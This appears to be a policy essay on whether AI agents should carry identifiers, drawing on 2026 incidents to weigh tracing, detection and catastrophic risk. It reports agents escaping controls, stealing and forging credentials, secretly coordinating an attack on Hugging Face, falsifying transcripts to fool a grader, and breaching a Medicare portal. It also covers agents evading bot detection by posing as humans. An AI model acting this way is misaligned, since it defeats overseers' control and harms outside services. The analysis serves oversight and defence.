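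A lawsuit needs a person or a company as the defendant, so an identifier at any level is not enough unless it leads to one. A deployment identifier leads to the company that wrote the agent's standing instructions, and an instance identifier leads to the user who gave the agent its task. If a sales agent lied to a customer because its user told it to, the instance's history would help show who was at fault.

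To stop one running agent, the deployer needs its instance ID. Switching off the machine may not work. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that one piece of hardware can process several instances together. A conversation can also move between machines, so switching one off might interrupt other users' agents while the poisoned one continues elsewhere. The deployer should instead refuse further requests from that instance and cancel its credentials. A SPIFFE identity would help the deployer find the right process, but *AI Identity* notes that it does not guarantee what the process will do next.

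Rules that don't specify whether they apply to the model, the deployment or the instance leave companies to decide. California's SB 53 requires leading developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control. *How to Count AIs* objects that the law doesn't explain how to attribute an evasion when the system consists of millions of instances that can start sub-agents. A developer could treat one escaped instance as an isolated fault or as evidence that every copy might escape. Since the copies share weights, the cautious approach would be to investigate them all, even if the developer shuts down only one.

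Links between instances add to the privacy risk of identifiers, because a shop that could follow the links might learn what the customer's other agents were doing. The deployer could keep the links itself and follow them only when investigating a complaint.

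## Whether agents would carry identifiers in practice

The evasion argument against identifiers is that the agents people most want to trace may be the least likely to show them. A scammer can choose an agent from a company that doesn't issue IDs, or download an open model and run it himself. He can also have his agent use an ordinary browser and pass as a person. Honest users still have to obtain IDs and give up some privacy.

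In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues mention that unreliable agents may put off legitimate users but may not stop a motivated criminal. A shop will probably stop using an agent that loses one order in 20, while a scammer whose agent fails 19 times in 20 may still make money.

The reply to the objection that scammers won't cooperate is that services can limit any agent that shows no ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could warn others away from agents without certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without HTTPS.

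Limiting agents without IDs works only if services can detect them, because people don't have agent IDs either. A forum that can't tell people from agents has to treat every visitor without an ID alike. If it admits them all, a scammer's agent gets in as a person. If it limits them all, people have to prove that they are people, perhaps with personhood credentials, which they can lend to an agent.

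### What agents disclose now

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and business platforms. They read public documents, tried demonstrations where they could and asked the developers for corrections. They didn't test what the agents send to websites.

| Practice | Agents, out of 30 |
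|---|---|
| No documented policy of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and IP addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself like Chrome, from a home or local internet connection | 6 |
| Signs its requests cryptographically | 1 (ChatGPT Agent) |

Some of the 21 may disclose that they are AI without documenting it. The figures for published addresses and signatures are more reliable, because a website can't check an address or a key that the developer hasn't published. One company, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human", so a scammer doesn't need any special skill to have an agent pose as a person.

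The survey is a year old, and signing may have spread since. It also counts products, not visits, so it doesn't show what share of agents' visits are signed or declared. If ChatGPT Agent made half of all visits, half would be signed even though the other 29 of the 30 products sign nothing. Cloudflare has reported that AI bots made up 8.7 per cent of requests for web pages in 2025, but that figure can include only the bots Cloudflare recognised.

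### Why honest companies may not identify their agents

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows that legitimate companies can also have a reason to avoid identification. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products weren't welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's agent.

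On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity in March, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the shopper's own computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the shopper's browser contacts Amazon. For this reason, the judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law. Amazon challenged the ruling, but the court left it in place in September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

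The ruling is narrow. The judges said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service, and a different design, in which Perplexity's servers contact the shop directly, might lead to a different result. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed its claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

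For now, American services have less legal power to make agents identify themselves, so they have to rely more on contracts and their own detection. Detection can work, as it did in September 2026, when Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, so Amazon must have recognised it some other way.

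Honest companies will therefore adopt IDs under a requirement only if they expect services to admit their agents. Senator Warner's bill would give them that assurance on the largest platforms. Where a service can refuse any agent it likes, a company with a lawful product may hide its agent to avoid being refused, as a scammer would.

### Telling agents from people

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum. They sent seven agents there, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome, for about 1,000 visits each, and asked 56 students to do each task three times on their own computers. They then trained software to sort the visitors.

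Browser details such as screen resolution and time zone didn't help much, because several agents used the same browser. Behaviour worked much better, since some agents pasted text instead of typing it, and some jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. The researchers' software detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected only one.

Agents also give themselves away in their headers, the technical information that a browser sends with each request. *Whose Agent Are You* (2026) examined the headers of six agents. In 89 per cent of its requests, Browser Use broke a rule that real browsers follow, despite its advertising. Skyvern came close to an ordinary browser but varied the order of its headers unusually often.

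These results are encouraging for services that want to spot today's popular agents. They are weaker evidence that services could spot criminals' agents, because the researchers tested unmodified agents. A scammer could program his agent to type at an uneven pace and move the mouse in curves. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. They have also published their software, which helps other researchers but would let a scammer test his agent against it.

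Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most visitors are people. Suppose a shop receives 1,000,000 visits, 20,000 of them from agents without IDs. Its detector catches 95 per cent of those agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of people:

- agents flagged: 0.95 × 20,000 = 19,000
- people flagged: 0.01 × 980,000 = 9,800

About a third of the flagged visits are from people. Blocking flagged visitors would lose the shop a lot of customers, so it makes more sense to limit how fast they can place orders.

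Even the 1 per cent may be an underestimate. Someone who fills in forms with a password manager, or who uses a keyboard because they can't hold a mouse, may look like an agent. A study of 56 students at one university can't show how often that would happen.

### People who pose as agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents only. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's key could post under its name.

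The site tried to check that posters were agents by making them solve a CAPTCHA designed for agents. But 10a Labs (2026) explains in *When Agents Talk* that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post by script. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

Li estimated how many accounts acted on their own from when they posted. Agents on the site ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence.

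Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, while 54.8 per cent scored above 1. The rest were unclear. Li checked the method using a security breach that took the site offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular timing reflects an attentive person. But timing doesn't show who wrote the posts, and a person could look autonomous by scheduling a script to run every four hours.

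The average owner on Moltbook had 88 agents, so a limit of ten posts a day per agent would still have let that owner make 880. To limit an owner's total activity, a service has to tie the limit to the person or company behind the agents, which requires identity binding or something like a personhood credential.

An ID doesn't prove that an AI is using it, either. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity. They propose that services ask visitors questions about a long written report, a task that is easy for language models but hard for simple programs. Eight models answered 96.5 per cent of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). This would make bulk spam more expensive for spammers who now run free scripts, but it wouldn't stop those willing to pay for a language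 model.

### How far the evasion argument holds

The evasion argument is strongest for deliberate criminals. A determined scammer can run his own model and make it behave like a person, and no study described here shows that a service could reliably stop him. An ID requirement would still remove his easiest option, logging in to a popular product and giving it instructions. That might deter less determined scammers, though nobody has measured how many.

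Detection matters less at services such as banks, which must identify every customer anyway. A scammer there needs a stolen or borrowed account whether or not he uses an agent, so the agent's ID also adds little protection against him.

The evasion argument is much weaker for careless users, because they aren't trying to evade anything. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunction, and the argument mainly concerns malicious use. A user who leaves an agent running and forgets about it will probably also leave its settings alone, so the agent will carry an ID if the deployer attaches one by default. So far, most developers haven't documented a default. Careless users who install open-source agents at home would have IDs only if the software requested them automatically.

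The argument that agents wouldn't carry identifiers in practice mostly fails for agents that malfunction under honest operators. An operator who wants to fix the agent has a good reason to let others identify and report it. If the deployer's servers add the ID to each request, a confused or hijacked agent can't easily drop it, although an agent that escapes its operator's systems might. The main exception is a company that hides its agent to avoid being blocked.

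The evasion argument is right that most of the burden of IDs would fall on honest people. But honest people presumably also run most of the agents that malfunction, and IDs would make those agents traceable.

### A trial that could settle the question

Moltbook is the closest thing to a test of limits on agents. According to Li, four accounts had produced about 32 per cent of all comments, and coordinated posting of that kind fell to 0.5 per cent of activity after the site intervened. This shows that a platform can suppress crude abuse, but there was no comparison group, and the site didn't require IDs that could be traced to a responsible person.

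A better trial might involve 40 similar forums. Half of them, chosen at random, would require agents to show an ID and would slow down any visitor that seemed to be an agent without one. The others would carry on as before. For three months before and after the change, researchers would count incidents of abuse, people slowed down by mistake, and agents that showed IDs. They would also send in test agents without IDs, because a forum's own statistics can't include the agents it fails to notice.

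Suppose abuse in the forums that require IDs falls from 50 incidents a month to 20. If the other forums stay at 50, the requirement has reduced abuse. If they rise to 80, the abuse has only moved, and the evasion argument holds for the people responsible. If abuse doesn't change in either group, the agents are either passing as people or caused little of the abuse, and the test agents would help to show which.

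The researchers should also record whether each incident was deliberate or accidental. IDs could be worth having even if deliberate abuse stayed the same, as long as accidents became rarer or ended sooner. For example, a forum might get just as much spam from scammers but have a malfunctioning agent switched off within an hour instead of a week.

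## Whether identifiers help against catastrophic risks

Catastrophic risks from AI include attacks that kill very large numbers of people and a loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Fraud, spam and faulty purchases, by contrast, happen often, each does limited harm, and the victim can sometimes get the money back. Researchers could run a trial to find out whether identifiers reduce spam, but not whether they prevent catastrophes.

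The difference matters because identifying an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. It only helps someone to stop it. Suppose an agent's harm builds up evenly over T days, and it takes t days to work out whose agent it is and stop it. The share of the harm prevented is then

1 − t/T

or nothing if t is larger than T. If a scam would have run for 90 days and someone stops it after nine, victims avoid 90 per cent of the losses. If an attack is over in three days, tracing it after nine prevents none of the damage. To matter in a catastrophe, identifiers would have to make tracing very fast or do something useful before the harm begins.

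### How identifiers might prevent a catastrophe

The argument for identifiers has four steps:

1. An agent can't do harm on a large scale without using other people's services, such as banks, laboratories and cloud companies.
2. Those services can ask for an ID and turn away, or look closely at, any agent that doesn't have one.
3. Agents that run on the same model often share its faults, so a report about one agent helps the developer to find and stop the others.
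4. Smaller incidents usually come before a catastrophe, and IDs let people connect them in time.

Chan and colleagues argue generally for restricting what agents can access. Hadfield and colleagues apply this argument to particularly dangerous services, suggesting that agents might have to provide information beyond an ID before they rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

Unidentified activity could most easily become suspicious at a company that makes DNA to order. If the company receives 1,000 orders a month from agents and all but ten come with an ID, its staff can telephone the ten customers. A public website can't do anything similar. Hadfield and colleagues cite a Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, so it is normal for an unidentified program to visit a website.

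New payment protocols for agents mostly standardise how agents pay, and do nothing to stop rogue agents from accumulating money. To prevent this, Hadfield and colleagues also suggest limiting the kinds of transaction agents can make and freezing accounts known to belong to rogue agents. IDs would help a bank find those accounts. But they expect that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse unregulated currencies unless a human authorises the payment. That seems weak protection against an agent that already ignores what its developer wants.

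Fast attribution might also prevent a dispute between countries. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, says that the attack of July 2026 would have been an international crisis if the model behind it had come from a Chinese company. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government under attack might blame someone sooner. A valid signature from an American laboratory would have calmed things down, but a missing signature would have proved nothing. A hostile state could also try to steal a rival's signing key and plant false evidence.

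### Why identifiers might not be enough

Much of the argument that identifiers don't help against catastrophic risks comes from people who support them for other purposes. Shavit and colleagues didn't consider the practices they proposed sufficient for catastrophic risks, and they admitted that IDs do little for a victim who never interacts with the agent.

That limitation is severe for mass-casualty attacks. A person who wants to make a pathogen might use an agent to plan the work, find suppliers and solve laboratory problems. Only the purchases involve someone who could ask for the agent's ID, and the person can make those without the agent. A DNA company would then see an ordinary human customer, so its best protection is to check who the customer is and what the order contains, whether or not an agent placed it.

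An ID that leads to a legal person makes redress possible, but no bond or lawsuit could compensate for thousands of deaths. The prospect of being sued also probably won't deter someone prepared to cause them.

The agents that matter most may also have no ID. Criminals can run their own agents and omit the ID, and the models available to them are improving. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the capabilities behind the attack soon. Hadfield and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI systems with no human principal that run on poorly monitored computers, and nobody would register such systems.

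In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues think that oversight layers, which let a person intervene in an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which undo those actions, are most useful against misuse and misalignment. They think communication and commitment protocols matter most for failures of cooperation between agents, citing Hammond and others on such failures. IDs and identity binding could help with both kinds of problem. The paper takes no position on which to build first, but oversight layers and rollbacks, unlike IDs, work even if few others adopt them. That is a good reason for a company worried about losing control of its own agents to start with them.

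Much of the disagreement depends on whether smaller incidents give warning before a catastrophe, and whether a lack of identification is what stops people from acting on that warning. Several incidents in 2026 provide evidence on both questions.

### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability. Reports by the two companies show how they worked out whose agents were responsible:

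- On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced an intrusion by autonomous agents. The company didn't know which model powered them, and had reported the matter to law enforcement.
- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own systems. Nobody yet had reason to connect it with Hugging Face.
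- On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.
- On 21 July, OpenAI told the public.

Tracing took nine days from the start of the attack and four from the announcement. It succeeded because two companies compared their findings. The server name was in effect an unintended identifier.

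A proper ID probably wouldn't have helped much in those three days. OpenAI could have added IDs to requests that left through its approved routes, but these agents had got around the controls meant to keep them offline. They also used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 of these credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Agents that do this would presumably use other people's IDs too.

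Credentials that also require a secret key would have been harder to reuse. But the report also describes agents that obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal services and used it to forge administrator credentials. If a company's agents can get the key that signs their IDs, a valid signature no longer shows which agent sent a request or whether the company approved it.

The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours, on a weekend. Even if every request had carried a reliable ID, someone at Hugging Face would have had to notice the intrusion, read the ID and reach someone at OpenAI with the authority to stop a test before then. Hugging Face also didn't need an ID to contain the attack, since it removed the agents from its systems before it knew whose they were.

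The delay did cause harm inside OpenAI, where agents kept attacking the company's own systems until 19 July. If Hugging Face had messaged OpenAI on 13 July, those attacks might have ended six days earlier.

### Warnings that came before the attack

The case for IDs looks better for the May incidents. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents used six such credentials to create a repository on the site. Both times, the agents reached the internet through a gateway that OpenAI provided, so OpenAI could have attached an ID to every request.

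Hugging Face could then have seen OpenAI's agents using the accounts of people unconnected with OpenAI. A complaint on 26 May would have reached OpenAI 46 days before the attack. OpenAI has no evidence that the agents' activity that day was connected to the July attack, so stopping those agents alone wouldn't have prevented it, but it might have led the company to look at what its other agents were doing.

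That assumes OpenAI would have acted, which its record gives reason to doubt. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff correctly traced the activity to a particular test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and tests of hacking ability resumed two days later.

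OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In June, the staff knew which test was responsible and let it continue, so a better identifier wouldn't have changed their decision. An outside complaint might have, because an outsider can go to the police or the press.

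*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written for Planned Obsolescence by one of the outside investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. This supports the claim that smaller incidents come first, but it also suggests there may be few of them, in which case it would be a mistake to rely on a long record of complaints.

### Finding the rest of the group

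METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how the agents worked together. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried it out with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had worked out how to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

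Links between parents and sub-agents would not have revealed this group, because the agents were working on separate tasks and found one another by chance. They gave themselves names that meant nothing to anyone outside the group, including one based on the agent's assigned task. One agent became an important coordinator. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator, often through other agents.

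An ID naming the company would have grouped all 700 agents, because all belonged to OpenAI. If agents from five companies had worked together instead, each company would have seen only its own, and an investigator would have needed the messages between the agents to identify the whole group. This is a serious gap for risks that come from many agents interacting, because a group that forms by itself has no common parent and may have no common owner.

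Stopping the model didn't fully solve the problem either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found files that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Even a perfect record of which agent started which would not have shown this connection, because it was made through files.

OpenAI also took ten days to find and shut down every copy of its own model. It started stopping the tests on 19 July, and by 23 July it had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. A complete internal register of running models, with an identifier for each version, might have cut the ten days to one. That speed would matter a great deal if a model were trying to avoid being shut down.

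A company should record an agent's identity and actions on systems that the agent can't change. The agents that METR's team investigated expected a grader to read their transcripts (the records of what they did), so they researched how to edit or falsify them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. That figure is approximate because the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, but it is enough to justify this precaution.

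Knowing whose agents they were also didn't explain why they had done it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months. It would do more than an ID to prevent a loss of control, because a company that has identified an agent without understanding its behaviour may train the next one to do the same thing.

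### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past repeated blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Australia's government learned of the incident 84 days later, on 10 September, when OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare.

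Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government released in November. They show that the delay had several causes:

| Period | Length | What was happening | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | At most 55 days | OpenAI had records of the agent's run but hadn't noticed the breach | Monitoring at OpenAI, or an ID if the agency had noticed the breach and complained |
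| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI had documented the breach but hadn't told the agency | A deadline for notifying victims |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | The email waited in a public inbox, then staff checked the claim and took the portal offline | A staffed contact point for urgent reports |

An ID could have helped only in the first period, and only if someone at Services Australia had been watching for intrusions. If the agency had seen the blocked requests and known that they came from OpenAI, it could have written to the company in June. Its staff confirmed the weakness in the portal only after OpenAI had described it to them, so they probably hadn't noticed anything.

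In the Medicare case, the operator had to warn the victim, whereas most proposals for identifiers are meant to let the victim find the operator. The operator also had to warn the victims of some smaller breaches connected with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI (2026) said in July 2026 that its agents had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners. An ID on the agent doesn't tell its operator whom to warn. A duty to report and a list of security contacts that companies can reach quickly help more.

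OpenAI's rules may not be strict enough for this. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes the reporting framework OpenAI published on 16 September, which puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, although the company intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication until the victim has fixed the weakness makes sense, but that is no reason to delay telling the victim. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said OpenAI had taken "way too long".

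One successful attribution did lead to another. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. If the two companies hadn't compared evidence in July, the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer.

### Agents that never leave the laboratory

Both incidents involved agents that OpenAI was using internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and only a small number of its staff used it. The Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July also happened during the company's own tests, which dated back to April. Anthropic therefore didn't need an outside register to learn whose agents they were, yet up to four months passed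 between the earliest breaches and the disclosure.

Most of the proposals for identifiers would miss such agents. Under them, a deployer would attach an ID to an agent that serves customers, or a user would register an agent that trades. A laboratory has no obvious reason to register an agent that isn't supposed to interact with anyone outside it. Neither Senator Warner's bill nor the EU's AI Act is aimed at agents like these, and outsiders wouldn't see the inventories required by the bill that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

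This is a serious omission because companies test their most capable models internally before anyone else can use them, sometimes with safeguards switched off. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that its tests would show what the models could really do.

Three changes would bring internal agents into an identification scheme fairly easily. A laboratory could sign every request that leaves through its approved gateways, as a bot's operator does under Web Bot Auth. The signature would contain only confirmation that the request came from an agent at that laboratory and an address for complaints. The laboratory could also keep a register of every model version and every running agent, store it on a system that agents can't reach, and let an auditor inspect it.

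Signed requests would have covered the agents that used Hugging Face credentials in May and probably the Medicare agent, since OpenAI had let it do research on the internet. They would not have covered the agents that found their own way out in July. But if all approved traffic from a laboratory is signed, unsigned traffic from its servers suggests that something has escaped, and the laboratory can set an alarm for it. This is the one setting where the claim that unidentified activity becomes suspicious already holds, because the laboratory controls all its machines and knows what traffic should leave them.

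The quarterly deployment cards that Hadfield and colleagues propose would also cover escape attempts, but they might have come too late. If OpenAI's quarter ended on 30 June, the card covering the events of May and June would have been published after that date, at most ten days before the attack. OpenAI would also have had to recognise the events as escape attempts, which the managers handling incidents in early July did not. An immediate report to a regulator would be better for anything this serious.

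Laboratories also have to divide their attention between IDs and direct monitoring. OpenAI says the monitoring safeguards on its public products would have classified the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. If it is right, switching on monitoring during the tests could have stopped the attack before it reached anybody else, which no ID could have done.

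### When people direct the agents

In all these cases, the company responsible eventually came forward. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Such cooperation makes attribution much easier, but nobody can count on it when people direct agents to do harm.

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, people directed agents that ran on Anthropic's model Claude. An ID would have let investigators trace an agent to a customer's account, but spies can open accounts under false names. Identity checks would have made this harder, but not impossible for a well-funded group.

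Even so, a company that runs the model can close an account without knowing who the customer is. If an ID showed the deployer and session, a victim could ask the company to do this at once, instead of waiting for it to notice the abuse. The spies would then have to open another account, which would delay them, perhaps by days for each account.

If the spies ran an open model on their own computers, there would be no account to close and no ID. Investigators would have to rely on the methods they already use against human hackers, such as comparing the servers and tools used in different attacks. These methods connected OpenAI to Hugging Face in four days, but OpenAI wanted to find the answer and had nothing to gain by hiding it.

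### Which catastrophic threats identifiers would reduce

The value of identifiers depends mostly on whether the operator wants to be found and whether the harm unfolds slowly enough for anyone to intervene.

| Threat | Likely value of identifiers | Evidence that would change this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's agent causes harm outside by accident | Useful if the laboratory signs its traffic and answers complaints | Incidents in which outsiders knew whose agent it was, complained, and got no response |
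| Agents from several companies cause harm together | Useful for seeing which companies are involved, but not for finding every member | A test in which IDs and shared records revealed such a group before it did damage |
| Spies or criminals direct agents to attack critical systems | Small, and mostly limited to agents that a company hosts | Cases in which a victim's report of an ID led a company to cut off an attack in progress |
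| Someone uses an agent to prepare a mass killing | Very small, except where the agent itself orders dangerous materials | Signs that attackers let agents place such orders instead of doing it themselves |
| An AI system escapes and avoids being shut down | Small once it has escaped, larger before, if the developer has registered every copy | A test in which capable agents failed to steal or forge IDs when they had good reason to try |

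The judgement on escaped systems rests on little evidence. OpenAI's agents stole and forged credentials, but they did so in systems with previously unknown weaknesses, and they were trying to pass a test, not to escape for good. An agent that needed money and computing power for months would have to present its stolen credentials many times, and each use would give somebody a chance to notice. Banks and chip providers could make it very difficult to keep using stolen credentials by requiring IDs bound to secret keys. Nearly all of them would have to do this, since an escaped system would need only a few that didn't.

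The judgement on laboratory accidents is the easiest to test. Twenty companies could agree to let a laboratory's agents make harmless but clearly improper requests to their websites at unannounced times. A random half of the companies would receive requests with a signature and a contact address, and the rest would receive unsigned ones. The researchers would measure how many companies noticed, how long each took to reach the laboratory, and how long the laboratory took to stop the agent. If signed requests usually led to a shutdown within the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed in July, IDs could help even in a fast attack. If most companies never noticed the requests, as probably happened with the Medicare portal, the money would be better spent on monitoring.
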